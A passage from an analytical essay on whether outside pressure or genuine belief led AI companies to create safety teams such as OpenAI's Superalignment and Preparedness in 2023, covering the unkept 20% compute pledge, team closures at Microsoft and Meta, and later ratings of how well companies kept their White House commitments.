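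OpenAI gave a technical reason for creating the Preparedness team. It said that models were improving and the risks would grow with them, so it wanted a group that could measure dangerous abilities, forecast new ones and protect against them. The team, led by Aleksander Mądry, would study how much damage people could do by misusing the most advanced models and what thieves might do with a stolen one. It would cover models from the next generation up to AGI.

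In its July announcement, OpenAI said existing staff were already addressing misuse, among other risks. By October it wanted a dedicated team for catastrophic misuse. During those 16 weeks, OpenAI signed the White House commitments, the summit approached, and Anthropic published a policy that tied its safety precautions to how dangerous its models became. This change fits the outside pressure explanation better than anything in the history of Superalignment does. But OpenAI had also had longer to learn from GPT-4, so the timing doesn't rule out other explanations.

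The table compares hazards to show how much of the new team's work was already familiar. The second column lists the severe risks for which outside experts tested GPT-4 before its release, according to OpenAI's account to the summit. The third lists the hazards that the White House commitments named for red-teaming, and the last lists the team's first subjects.

| Hazard | Tested in GPT-4 | White House list, July 2023 | Preparedness, October 2023 |
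|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological and radiological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Models that copy themselves | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Control of other software or machinery | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bias | No | Yes | No |
| Persuasion tailored to individuals | No | No | Yes |

Four of the hazards Preparedness covered were also in the GPT-4 tests, and three were on the White House list. The difference is too small to prove which list OpenAI copied, and the companies may have helped officials write theirs. But most of the team's subjects were already in the GPT-4 tests, so OpenAI can't have first learned of them from the government. The exception is persuasion, which neither earlier list included as a separate danger.

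OpenAI recruited publicly for Preparedness and named no earlier team that would join it. It asked for applicants and launched a contest for ideas about catastrophic misuse, offering up to ten winners $25,000 each in credit for using its models. It planned to look for recruits among the best entrants. Hundreds of people entered, and about 70% of them worried about models making malicious people more persuasive. The contest was probably useful research, and it also gave OpenAI publicity and a list of candidates for little cash. Keeping existing staff is a less likely motive here, because OpenAI was filling the new team with people it had yet to hire.

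### What Preparedness had to do with the commitments

Mądry explained the team to legislators at a Senate forum on AI six weeks after its launch. In *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*, Mądry (2023) wrote that OpenAI had launched the team because AI development was accelerating across the industry and the company wanted to "double down" on preventing catastrophes. He added only near the end, after listing OpenAI's other safety work, that the team was "one more way" in which the company was meeting its July commitments.

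OpenAI (2023) used almost the same sentence twelve days later in the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the document that set out how the team would work. The two statements are therefore a single piece of evidence. OpenAI did not say in either one that it would not have created the team without the commitments. "One more way" of keeping a promise could describe work that began because of the promise or work that happened to satisfy it.

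Mądry was speaking to senators who were deciding whether to regulate his employer, so he had good reason to show that voluntary promises worked and an incentive to exaggerate the government's influence. This makes his testimony weaker support for the pressure model than it first appears. OpenAI had an equally good reason to emphasise the importance of the research when it was recruiting for Superalignment. The contrast between the two teams' stated purposes may therefore reflect whom OpenAI was addressing as much as why it acted.

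The framework went well beyond what OpenAI had promised the White House. It set four levels of risk, from low to critical, for each of four dangers. A model that gave existing experts meaningfully better help in making a known chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon would count as medium. One that let someone with basic training in a relevant field make such a weapon would count as high. OpenAI would release a model only if its risk was medium or lower after safeguards, and would continue developing one only if the risk was high or lower. The team would repeat its tests whenever the effective compute behind a model more than doubled.

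The July commitments did not include the limits in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. If OpenAI had wanted only to show compliance, it could have promised more red-teaming. This suggests that the limits came from beliefs about risk, alarm at new abilities, or the convictions of the people who wrote the framework, rather than from outside pressure. But OpenAI called its thresholds speculative. It also chose the limits, ran the tests and could rewrite the document, which it described as "living", so the limits restricted it less than weaker rules enforced by someone else would have.

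Imitation may explain the framework's form. OpenAI acknowledged other organisations for publishing Responsible Scaling Policies, the name Anthropic had given its policy in September, and encouraged more companies to adopt similar approaches. In its report to the summit, OpenAI said it preferred a different name because a model can become much more capable through better algorithms, without an increase in the scale of training. The objection is reasonable, but it also shows that OpenAI was comparing its plan with a rival's.

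When OpenAI announced the Preparedness team, it called the planned document a "Risk-Informed Development Policy", but in the summit report of the same date it used the name "Preparedness Framework". It published the framework on 18 December, nearly eight weeks later. The inconsistency suggests that the summit determined the date of the announcement, and that the work was less advanced than a launch would normally imply. It doesn't show that the summit was why OpenAI wanted the team.

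### The report to the British summit

OpenAI's report to the summit listed both teams under the heading "Priority research and investment on societal, safety, and security risks". The heading resembles the seventh White House promise, on research into the risks AI poses to society. When it announced Preparedness, OpenAI also said the report covered work "within the scope of our voluntary commitments". A government official who read the report could easily conclude that both teams resulted from the July agreement.

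Yet OpenAI announced Superalignment before it signed that agreement. Talks with the White House were probably under way by then, so the company may have known what it was about to promise and set up the team partly to fulfil it. Or it may have created the team for other reasons and later counted it towards the promise. No published record of the talks shows that officials asked for a team like Superalignment.

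Superalignment's subject makes it more likely that OpenAI relabelled the team to fit the seventh promise. The promise mentioned bias, discrimination and privacy, but when OpenAI announced Superalignment, it had assigned bias and discrimination to other staff, and the new team would study AI systems that did not yet exist. The promise also included a general commitment to advance AI safety research. Superalignment clearly fits that commitment, as almost any alignment team would. If OpenAI had designed the team around the promise, it would probably have included at least one of the issues the promise named.

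The wording of OpenAI's report also suggests this. OpenAI described work that predated the commitments, including the GPT-4 tests and the safety board it shared with Microsoft. It noted that some newer projects had begun since the commitments, such as a working group with other companies on reporting dangerous abilities and research on recognising AI-generated images. It did not say this about either team, only that it was "creating two new teams", although it had announced Superalignment 113 days earlier.

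OpenAI would have listed Superalignment in the report whether or not outside pressure led it to create the team, because Superalignment was its most ambitious safety project and the readers were governments. The listing is therefore weak evidence about why the team was created. The evidence that outside pressure led to Preparedness is stronger, since OpenAI announced that team after making the promises, assigned it hazards close to those on the White House list and timed the launch for the summit. But the government's influence is clearer in the date and presentation of Preparedness than in the decision to create it.

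## How much staff and computing power the new teams received

Superalignment and Preparedness should have received roughly what OpenAI promised if its leaders' fears determined their budgets, and much less if OpenAI decoupled the teams from its daily work. Superalignment is easier to check because OpenAI promised it a specific share of compute, although the promise was less specific than it sounded.

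### A promise with several meanings

In July 2023 OpenAI dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to aligning superintelligence over the next four years. Leike told Filan that this was a share of both the computing power OpenAI could already use and what it had ordered. He said the share had to be large enough to show that the company was serious, but that people would have doubted OpenAI could deliver a much larger one and still train frontier models. He thought the commitment might exceed all other investments in alignment combined. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, in the 2026 New Yorker article that Zvi excerpts, estimated that it was potentially worth more than a billion dollars.

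OpenAI did not say in the announcement how much compute it had secured, or how it would spread the share over the four years. The share applied only to compute secured by mid-2023. The South China Morning Post described it as a fifth of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which readers could take to mean a fifth of all the compute the company would have until 2027.

The difference matters because AI companies were buying chips quickly. Suppose, with invented figures, that OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute a year in 2023 and that capacity then grew to 250, 500 and 1,000 units. If it spent 20 units on alignment over four years, or 5 a year, that would be 5% of a capacity of 100 but only 2% of a capacity of 250. The table gives the units spent on alignment each year under four readings, with their share of that year's capacity in brackets.

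| Reading of the promise | Year 1 (100) | Year 2 (250) | Year 3 (500) | Year 4 (1,000) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of all capacity, including new chips | 20 (20%) | 50 (20%) | 100 (20%) | 200 (20%) | 370 |
| A fifth of the 2023 capacity, every year | 20 (20%) | 20 (8%) | 20 (4%) | 20 (2%) | 80 |
| 20 units in all, spread evenly | 5 (5%) | 5 (2%) | 5 (1%) | 5 (0.5%) | 20 |
| 20 units in all, mostly in the last year | 1 (1%) | 1 (0.4%) | 1 (0.2%) | 17 (1.7%) | 20 |

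The company has 1,850 units over the four years, so alignment gets between about 1% and 20% of its compute, depending on how the promise is read. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cites a source who said OpenAI never explained to the team whether it meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or perhaps 1% or 2% for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. If OpenAI meant the last of these, nobody could show before mid-2027 that it had broken its promise, and mid-2027 was also Leike's deadline for solving the problem.

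It was also unclear who would get the compute. OpenAI first promised it "to this effort", in the sentence that introduced the new team. Further down the page, OpenAI promised the compute to the problem of aligning superintelligence and said it expected many teams to contribute. About two weeks later, Leike told Wiblin that the compute was for the problem, "not necessarily for this particular team", because his researchers might develop a method that another team would then run on a large scale.

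Leike also told Wiblin that the pledge much more than tripled OpenAI's investment in alignment, and that nobody had forced the company to make it. The voluntary commitments, which OpenAI signed at about the time of the interview, did not require the pledge. But companies also respond to pressure that falls short of force, and Leike was recruiting, which gave him a reason to present the pledge favorably.

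A year later OpenAI described the promise even more broadly. In July 2024, after reports that the company was neglecting safety, five senators wrote to Altman. In the letter, published by the Office of Senator Schatz, they asked what steps OpenAI was taking to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research or, if it wasn't doing so, what the actual percentage was. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would keep its promise of 20% for safety-related research over multiple years, BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. Altman then posted that the promise was for safety efforts across the entire company, according to NDTV (2024).

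OpenAI's 2023 announcement supports Altman's claim that the compute was never reserved for one team, but not the change from "superintelligence alignment" to "safety". OpenAI had treated misuse, bias and the safety of current models as separate from superintelligence alignment. Leike had also told Filan that more than a hundred people, perhaps hundreds, in other parts of the company were working on training current models to do what people want. If OpenAI counted the compute those people used as safety spending, it could meet much of a 20% target by improving ChatGPT.

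### What Superalignment received

About half a dozen people familiar with Superalignment told Kahn that it never received anything close to a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. They said the team got far less through the company's ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could also ask for "flex" compute, extra chips for projects that came up between budget meetings. Managers routinely refused the team's requests. According to the sources, Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn's questions.

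Farrow and Marantz reported two years later that, according to four people who had worked on the team or closely with it, the team received only 1% to 2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team said most of this was on OpenAI's oldest cluster, with its worst chips. The researchers believed that OpenAI was saving better hardware for work that made money. OpenAI disputes that explanation for the old chips, but its denial does not address how much compute the team received.

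The two articles may share some sources, so they may have fewer than ten between them. Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in OpenAI, and disappointed researchers may remember the refusals better than the approvals. But Leike complained publicly under his own name when he resigned in May 2024, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that its research was getting harder to do.

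A share of 1% or 2% doesn't by itself prove that OpenAI broke its commitment. In the invented example, a company that spread 20 units evenly would be giving alignment 2% by the second year, and one that saved most of the compute for the end would be giving even less. But Farrow and Marantz report that when Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. Her reply suggests that OpenAI wasn't saving the compute for later, since she could then have told him to wait.

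The team wanted more compute than it got, since managers were refusing its requests, though it might also have had too few good uses for the compute. In 2023 Leike said that his researchers still had much to learn about using it well and that no existing alignment method was ready to run at scale, so a slow start would have been sensible. The team did publish a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but a source told Kahn that the lack of compute had held back its more ambitious ideas.

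### Before and after November 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, who returned within days after most of the staff rebelled. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, publicly regretted his part, left the board and never came back to work. According to Kahn's sources, he had no role in directing Superalignment after Thanksgiving, so the team spent more than half of its existence without its more powerful leader. The sources said nobody else on the team had enough influence within the company to win arguments about compute.

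Five sources told Kahn that the team's problems with compute worsened after the dismissal. One disagreed and said the problems had existed from the beginning. Both accounts could be correct, since a shortage that began in July could have worsened by December. If the shortage started at once, OpenAI's leaders probably either never expected to deliver the compute or discovered almost immediately that they couldn't. If it started in November, they may have meant the promise when they made it and abandoned it after falling out with Sutskever.

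The shortage worsened in late November, and the quarrel inside OpenAI explains that timing better than a drop in outside pressure does. There was little sign of such a drop, since the executive order and the Bletchley summit were only weeks old and Mądry addressed a Senate forum in December.

### Staff numbers

Leike told Filan that Superalignment had about 20 people in July 2023. He expected perhaps 30 by the end of the year and thought it unlikely that the team would exceed 100 within four years, because AI systems would do most of the extra work. Kahn reports that about 25 people remained when OpenAI broke up the team in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike had left. The net increase of about five doesn't show how many people joined or left, and several safety researchers from different teams had left OpenAI in the preceding months.

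Many of Superalignment's first 20 members already worked at OpenAI. Leike explained that the earlier alignment team had a practical part, which worked on the company's most capable current models, especially GPT-4, and a scalable part, which worked on problems that did not exist yet. After ChatGPT became a major product, other teams took over the practical work, while Superalignment continued the scalable work. According to one essay, scalable alignment had about seven people in early 2023, so the group seems to have nearly tripled by July. But AIwire reported that Superalignment had absorbed most of the old alignment team, so some of that growth came from existing staff. The number of outside hires is unknown.

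Press reports during the November crisis put OpenAI's staff at about 770 people, so Superalignment, with 20 to 30, made up roughly 3% or 4% of the company. The team grew by about a quarter from July 2023 to May 2024. OpenAI as a whole probably grew faster, given ChatGPT's success, so Superalignment probably became a smaller part of the company even while it was hiring. The team's reported share of compute was lower than its share of staff, even though many other OpenAI employees worked in jobs such as law and sales that involved no experiments.

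Preparedness's resources are harder to measure. In December 2023, about six weeks after the launch, Mądry (2023) described Preparedness as "a new team I'm building" in *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, named two members and urged his audience to apply. Later that month, IBJ's *OpenAI lays out plan for dealing with dangers of AI* reported that the team would hire researchers, national security experts and policy professionals, and that Mądry was beginning talks with the agency that oversees American nuclear technology. The team was probably still very small, but neither Mądry nor OpenAI gave a headcount. Outsiders have even found it hard to tell whether the team exists. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) reported that the Financial Times had said in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team, and that OpenAI denied it.

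OpenAI restated the 20% pledge in its October 2023 report to the British summit but promised no specific resources for Preparedness, so it had no resource target to miss for that team. The team may also have needed less compute, since testing a finished model usually takes far less compute than training a new one.

Mądry's plans would have tied Preparedness closely to the rest of OpenAI. He said it would report monthly to the company's leaders and to a new safety advisory group, which would draw members from the research, product and safety teams and make recommendations under the Preparedness Framework. A small team with a say in releases could influence a company more than a larger one whose research the product managers could ignore. This counts against the view that Preparedness was designed to be decoupled from the company's other work, though in December 2023 it was still mostly a plan.

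### Explanations for the shortfall

The Superalignment team was short of compute, and OpenAI usually favored other uses of its chips when they conflicted with the team's needs. This weakens the claim that OpenAI's leaders set budgets according to their fears about AI, but several explanations fit the pattern about equally well.

Decoupling is one possible explanation for the shortfall. Reporters and legislators could see the announcement, the team's famous co-leader and the research paper, but not the quarterly compute budget. Senators asked about the promised 20% of compute in July 2024, after Kahn's sources had made the shortfall public. Even then, Kwon restated the promise without saying how much compute OpenAI had provided.

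Competition for chips could have produced the same shortfall even if nobody intended to mislead. A four-year promise has to be kept through sixteen quarterly budget meetings, and at each one it might have seemed reasonable to favor a more urgent request from a product team or for a large training run. Even managers who sincerely feared extinction could have done this if they believed, as OpenAI's 2018 charter argued, that the company had to be at the cutting edge to make AI safe.

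OpenAI's leaders may also have changed their minds about which research was useful. In reply to Leike's resignation, Altman and Brockman wrote that the company needed rigorous testing and "a very tight feedback loop". Kahn took this to mean a much greater emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical work to make future models safe. Someone worried about catastrophe could defend that choice, since researchers can check their ideas against existing models. But the choice also suited a company with products to release, and Altman and Brockman stated it only after the team had collapsed, so it may be a later justification.

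The compute that Superalignment did receive is some evidence that someone in charge cared about its work. If a fifth of the secured compute was worth $1 billion, then 1% or 2% would be worth roughly $50 million to $100 million, though less if the chips were old. Donors connected with effective altruism gave $100 million or more to the whole field in 2022, so this would be a large sum by comparison, and a company interested only in appearances could have spent much less.

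## How different companies responded to the same pressure

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House's voluntary commitments in July 2023. All seven dealt with the White House in the same months, yet that year OpenAI and Anthropic started new work on preventing catastrophe while Microsoft and Meta closed safety teams. Pressure that affected every company equally can't explain these differences, so they must come from what the leaders believed, how exposed each company was, or its business, such as the race to sell AI products.

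### The seven companies compared

The guest list for the White House meeting on 4 May 2023 is one measure of companies' exposure to outside pressure that doesn't depend on their own safety work. It included the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI but not those of Amazon, Inflection or Meta. The measure is crude because the list reflects how advanced a company was as well as how closely officials were watching it, since the White House fact sheet preserved by AGORA described the four as companies "at the forefront of AI innovation".

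| Company | Extinction statement | Safety teams and policies in 2023 | At the 4 May meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Chief executive signed | Announced Superalignment and Preparedness | Yes |
| Anthropic | Chief executive signed | Published its Responsible Scaling Policy | Yes |
| Google | Head of Google DeepMind signed | Google DeepMind's safety staff grew by 39% | Yes |
| Microsoft | Chief technology officer signed | Closed its ethics and society team | Yes |
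| Inflection | Chief executive signed, perhaps late | No new or closed team known | No |
| Meta | No leader signed | Broke up its Responsible AI team | No |
| Amazon | Nobody signed | No new or closed team known | No |

The entry for Inflection is the least certain. The Center for AI Safety's online list of signatories describes Mustafa Suleyman as Inflection's chief executive. Microsoft hired him in March 2024 (UKTN, 2024), so he very probably signed before then. But when the Center announced the statement, it named five companies whose executives had signed, and Inflection was not one of them.

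All seven companies also published safety policies for the Bletchley summit. The UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* lists six of them, and a second UK government page adds Inflection. Every company therefore did both things governments asked, signing the commitments and publishing a policy, but the companies differed much more in what they did without being asked.

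### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. The policy deals with catastrophic risks, which Anthropic (2023) defined as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that this could happen if people such as terrorists used a model to make biological weapons, or if a model acted on its own against its designers' intentions.

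Anthropic's policy sorts models into "AI safety levels" and attaches safety procedures to each. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written for the British government, the company most emphasized its promise to pause the training of more powerful models, or delay releasing them, whenever it could not meet the safety procedures for their level.

None of the July commitments includes a pause. A pause could make a young company lose its place in the market, so promising one is better evidence that a company believes in the risks than signing a one-sentence statement. But Anthropic gave up nothing on the day it promised to pause under certain conditions. It also set those conditions itself and could change them, as it later did.

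Anthropic credited the idea for its scaling policy to the Alignment Research Center, the non-profit that had tested early versions of GPT-4. Five weeks after Anthropic published the policy, the UK included "responsible capability scaling" in a list of good practices for AI companies. Anthropic wrote that it was "heartened" by the government's support for such policies and wanted all frontier developers to adopt them. It added that "this motivated" the publication of its own. "This" could mean the government's support or Anthropic's hope that other developers would follow, so the sentence fits both the pressure model and the belief model. Either way, part of what the British government was asking companies to do had come from worried researchers.

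Google DeepMind's safety staff grew in 2023, but it announced nothing that year comparable to OpenAI's Superalignment. In October it told the UK that it was still preparing its approach to the risks of future models. In February 2024 it set up an AI Safety and Alignment organisation under Anca Dragan, a computer scientist from the University of California, Berkeley. WinBuzzer's *Google DeepMind Unveils New AI Safety and Alignment Organization* (2024) presented this as a rival to Superalignment. Two months later, according to UKTN, Google moved its responsible-AI teams into DeepMind. The company later published its own Frontier Safety Framework.

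Google DeepMind's safety staff grew before the new name and the framework, so the growth fits belief in the risk better than outside pressure. The new organisation and the framework look more like copying, since OpenAI and Anthropic had already produced something similar. Google DeepMind gave the work to Dragan, who had already said publicly that she took the danger seriously when she signed the extinction statement as a Berkeley professor.

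### Teams that Microsoft and Meta closed

Microsoft began shrinking its ethics and society team before ChatGPT came out. The team helped product designers apply the company's responsible AI principles. In 2020 it had about 30 people, including engineers, designers and philosophers, according to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*. In October 2022 Microsoft moved most of them to other work, leaving about seven. On 6 March 2023 it closed the team as part of cutting 10,000 jobs across the company.

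Platformer obtained a recording of the meeting that followed the October cut. John Montgomery, a Microsoft vice-president for AI, told the team that pressure from Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, and Satya Nadella, the chief executive, was "very very high" to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. One employee asked him to reconsider. Montgomery declined because "the pressures remain the same", but he said the team was evolving and would not go away. Microsoft closed the team five months later.

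The pressure Montgomery described came from competition. Microsoft told investors that every 1% of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year. ChatGPT's success led journalists and legislators to ask companies about safety, but it also gave managers a reason to move safety staff into product work. An analyst who measured only outside pressure would miss the second effect.

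Scott signed the extinction statement twelve weeks after the team closed. The two acts are consistent because the team dealt with a different kind of harm, and an executive who feared extinction might still regard that work as less urgent than a product launch. In one of its last memos, the team warned that Microsoft's image generator could imitate living artists so closely that its pictures were almost impossible to tell from the originals. The team proposed blocking artists' names from requests. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft launched the tool in test countries without doing so, but Microsoft said it had changed the tool in response to the memo.

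Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules, and told Platformer, without giving figures, that it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI over six years. Closing its AI ethics team also brought bad publicity. Meyer (2023) criticised the decision eight days later in *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*, when press coverage of AI had already multiplied. Microsoft evidently decided that closing the team was worth the bad publicity, though no government had yet asked it for safety promises.

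In its reply to the UK before the Bletchley summit, dated 20 October 2023, Meta (2023) wrote that it continued "to invest in our Responsible AI Team", which worked on privacy, fairness, accountability and transparency. In November it broke up the team. The business news site Verdict reported that most of the staff went to the group that builds Meta's generative AI products, created that February, and the rest joined its AI infrastructure division. Meta had laid off some of the team's members earlier in the year, according to TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team*.

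Meta's treatment of the team comes close to decoupling, since the company told a government about the team as evidence of its responsibility and dissolved it the following month. A more favourable reading is that safety staff have more influence when they work beside the people who build the products. Verdict reported that the former members would keep supporting responsible AI work across the company. But Montgomery had also told Microsoft's staff that the work was moving into the product teams, so employees had reason to be sceptical of this argument.

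Meta was absent from the 4 May meeting but still drew attention. Platformer's March newsletter also mentioned a lawsuit claiming that Meta's executives knew their platforms could harm teenagers. Meta may have faced less pressure than OpenAI over AI but more over almost everything else. Its leaders' doubts about extinction don't explain the team's break-up either, because the team worked on unrelated subjects.

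Both closures affected teams that worked on present-day harms, while the new teams and policies at OpenAI and Anthropic dealt mainly with catastrophic risks. Reporters and legislators were asking mostly about present-day harms, so a company that only wanted to satisfy them would have protected its ethics team. The British government concentrated on the most severe risks, so its summit could explain some of the shift. The charge that companies talk about catastrophe as a distraction, because it is an easier subject for them, could also explain some of it. But Microsoft's team was almost gone before anyone announced the summit, and the simplest explanation for its closure is that the team slowed products down.

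### The Frontier Model Forum and its fund

Four of the seven companies also responded jointly. On 26 July, five days after the White House ceremony, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. According to the joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, it would advance safety research, develop ways of testing models and build a public library of solutions. *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members of what may be the first real AI lobby* (Confino, 2023) described it as a trade organisation formed to help shape new regulations. The Forum could easily serve both purposes, as trade bodies often do.

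Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which founded the Frontier Model Forum, were the same four companies whose heads had gone to the White House in May 2023. Exposure to outside pressure would explain why these four founded it, but so would their technical capability or a sincere belief that AI was dangerous. Leaders from all four had signed the statement on extinction risk from AI. Amazon and Meta joined the Forum in May 2024.

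On 25 October, the day before OpenAI announced Preparedness, the Forum named its first director, Chris Meserole, who had worked on technology policy at the Brookings Institution. It also launched an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million for independent researchers, mainly to develop tests for dangerous abilities. The companies shared the cost with donors, including Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, according to OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023). The David and Lucile Packard Foundation was also named, but it had not formally committed the money it intended to contribute.

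The four companies called the fund "an important part of fulfilling" their White House promise to help outsiders find flaws in their systems. It is the clearest example of a White House promise leading to spending on safety research, but also one of the cheapest. Even if the donors had given nothing and the companies had provided the whole $10 million themselves, they would have given an average of $2.5 million each. OpenAI's promise of compute for Superalignment was potentially worth more than a billion dollars.

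The fund made its first grants in April 2024. The Meridian Institute, which ran the fund, announced its own closure in June 2025, and the Frontier Model Forum took over. In December 2025, more than two years after the fund's launch, the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 recipients chosen from over 100 proposals. They had received more than $5 million in total for projects such as monitoring AI agents for scheming and testing whether AI could help people make biological weapons. The remaining money will go to narrow projects on urgent problems, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page.

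### Whether the companies kept their promises

Researchers rated the companies at three points between October 2023 and July 2026. Each group used a different standard.

| Company | UK good practice, October 2023 | White House commitments, end of 2024 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | 80.0% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 74% | 83.3% | C |
| Google | 75% (Google DeepMind) | 76.7% | C (Google DeepMind) |
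| Microsoft | 75% | 73.3% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 58% | 66.7% | Not graded |
| Meta | 48% | 66.7% | D+ |
| Inflection | Not graded | 36.7% | Not graded |

The October 2023 scores come from Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, a group of 15 researchers who compared six companies' replies to the UK government with its 42 recommended practices. They gave each practice two points if the company met it, one if it perhaps did and none if it didn't. Anthropic led partly because it was the only company that had already published a scaling policy. Meta lost points on protecting model weights and preventing misuse, both of which are difficult for a company that lets outsiders download its models. All six met the recommendation to conduct AI safety research, which the researchers thought might mean the government had worded it too vaguely.

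Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored whether companies had kept their promises. They covered the seven July signatories, the eight companies that joined in September 2023, and Apple, which joined in July 2024. They split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no items in the commitments' own words, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models. Two researchers scored every company on every item and agreed on 75.6% of the 480 judgements. The whole group discussed the rest. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the item required.

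The average score was 53%, and Apple came last with 13.3%. The July signatories averaged 69.0% and the September group 44.6%. Most of the spread among the July signatories comes from Inflection, since the other six scored between 66.7% and 83.3%. Inflection was a start-up that lost its chief executive nine months before the scoring ended, so it may have had few documents to judge.

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 items, but it missed the one on empowering trust and safety teams. To earn that point, a company had to name such a team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. All seven July signatories had promised to empower these teams, but Wang and colleagues accepted the published evidence of only two, Google and Inflection. Those two earned the point because they made the team's assessments part of launching a model and let it use a full range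 of tools to block malicious users. Trust and safety teams usually deal with abuse of existing products, so this result is weak evidence about alignment teams. The total score is also a poor measure of safety staffing, since Inflection earned this point but had the lowest total of the seven.

The scores may be higher than the companies deserved. Wang and colleagues excluded press reports and leaks, so reports that OpenAI's Superalignment team did not get the compute it was promised could not lower the company's score. They also gave credit for a good step even when the company did something else that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. Several companies earned full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images because they made no models that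 produced either.

Other scores may be too harsh. Companies averaged 17% on protecting model weights, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (Wang and colleagues also give an average of 22.9%, but the lower figure fits the individual scores they describe.) Meta scored zero, although it had told the UK that it used insider-threat detection programmes to protect its computing environments. Companies also have good reasons not to publish their security details.

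Wang and colleagues had no scores from before July 2023, so they could not show whether the commitments changed what companies did. They suspected that the July signatories scored higher because their practices already fitted the promises better. Meta similarly told the UK that it had joined because the commitments reflected things it had been building into its products "for years". If that is true, signing changed little of what Meta did.

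The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the latest independent rating, covers evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, including tests for dangerous abilities, whistleblower protection and alignment research. On a scale where an A is worth 4 points, Anthropic averaged 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32. Marks were lowest for existential safety, meaning a company's plans for preventing AI from escaping human control. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+ there, Google DeepMind a D and Meta an F.

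The Future of Life Institute's index is a poor test of whether companies that issue warnings also have good practices, because its scores partly depend on the warnings. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a public statement on superintelligence in October 2025, and another is whether it answered the institute's survey. The institute also published the pause letter, and David Krueger, one of the index's seven reviewers, initiated the extinction statement. The index's experts nevertheless concluded that reassuring messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI did not match the companies' conduct.

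Meta came last among these four companies in all three ratings, while the order of the other three changed each time. The outside pressure on these companies varied over those three years, so the gap between Meta and the rest probably reflects lasting differences between the companies, possibly in their leaders' beliefs or their business models. Meta's open release of its models also lowers its score in some of these ratings, whatever its managers think about risk.

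### Separating belief from exposure

The companies behaved most alike when a government made a specific request. All seven signed the July commitments, including Amazon and Meta, whose leaders had not signed the extinction statement, so companies evidently didn't need to believe in the extinction risk to respond to pressure. Amazon and Meta also published scaling policies after a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies agreed to do so. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a review by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that every July signatory except Inflection had such a policy by December 2025.

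Companies differed much more in their work on catastrophic risk in 2023. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly did more of it than the others. Leaders or founders of all three had voiced or acted on fears about advanced AI before ChatGPT, when outside pressure was low. This is the best evidence in the comparison that belief was a cause, and it also fits the release model.

But three out of seven companies is a very small sample. If the three had been chosen at random, there would be 35 possible groups. All three would come from the five companies with signatories to the extinction statement in 10 of those groups (29%), so a link between signing and doing more could easily be chance. All three would come from the four companies at the May meeting in 4 groups (11%). Only one group (about 3%) would match the three companies with early fears on record.

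The last figure has two weaknesses. The same three companies trained the most capable AI models in 2023, so the capability model fits exactly as well as the belief model. And anyone can find a grouping that fits seven companies after seeing what they did, so the true chance of such a match is well above 3%.

Microsoft and Inflection are the most useful cases for separating the effects of outside pressure and belief in AI risk. Microsoft was highly exposed to that pressure but closed a team, mostly before governments became involved. Inflection was less exposed and its chief executive signed the extinction statement, but there is no known record of it creating a team for catastrophic risks. Neither exposure nor a signature predicted what these two companies did. Both may have had simpler reasons, since Inflection was a small start-up and Microsoft relied on another company's models.

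The seven companies were connected to one another. In October 2023, when the UK asked about scaling policies, Microsoft referred to the one OpenAI was still writing. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and Suleyman had co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Legg. Some of the companies' responses may therefore have come from ideas already shared by a few people who had known each other for years, rather than from each company reacting separately to the same pressure.

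## Statements and teams as outside pressure fell and rose, 2024 to 2026

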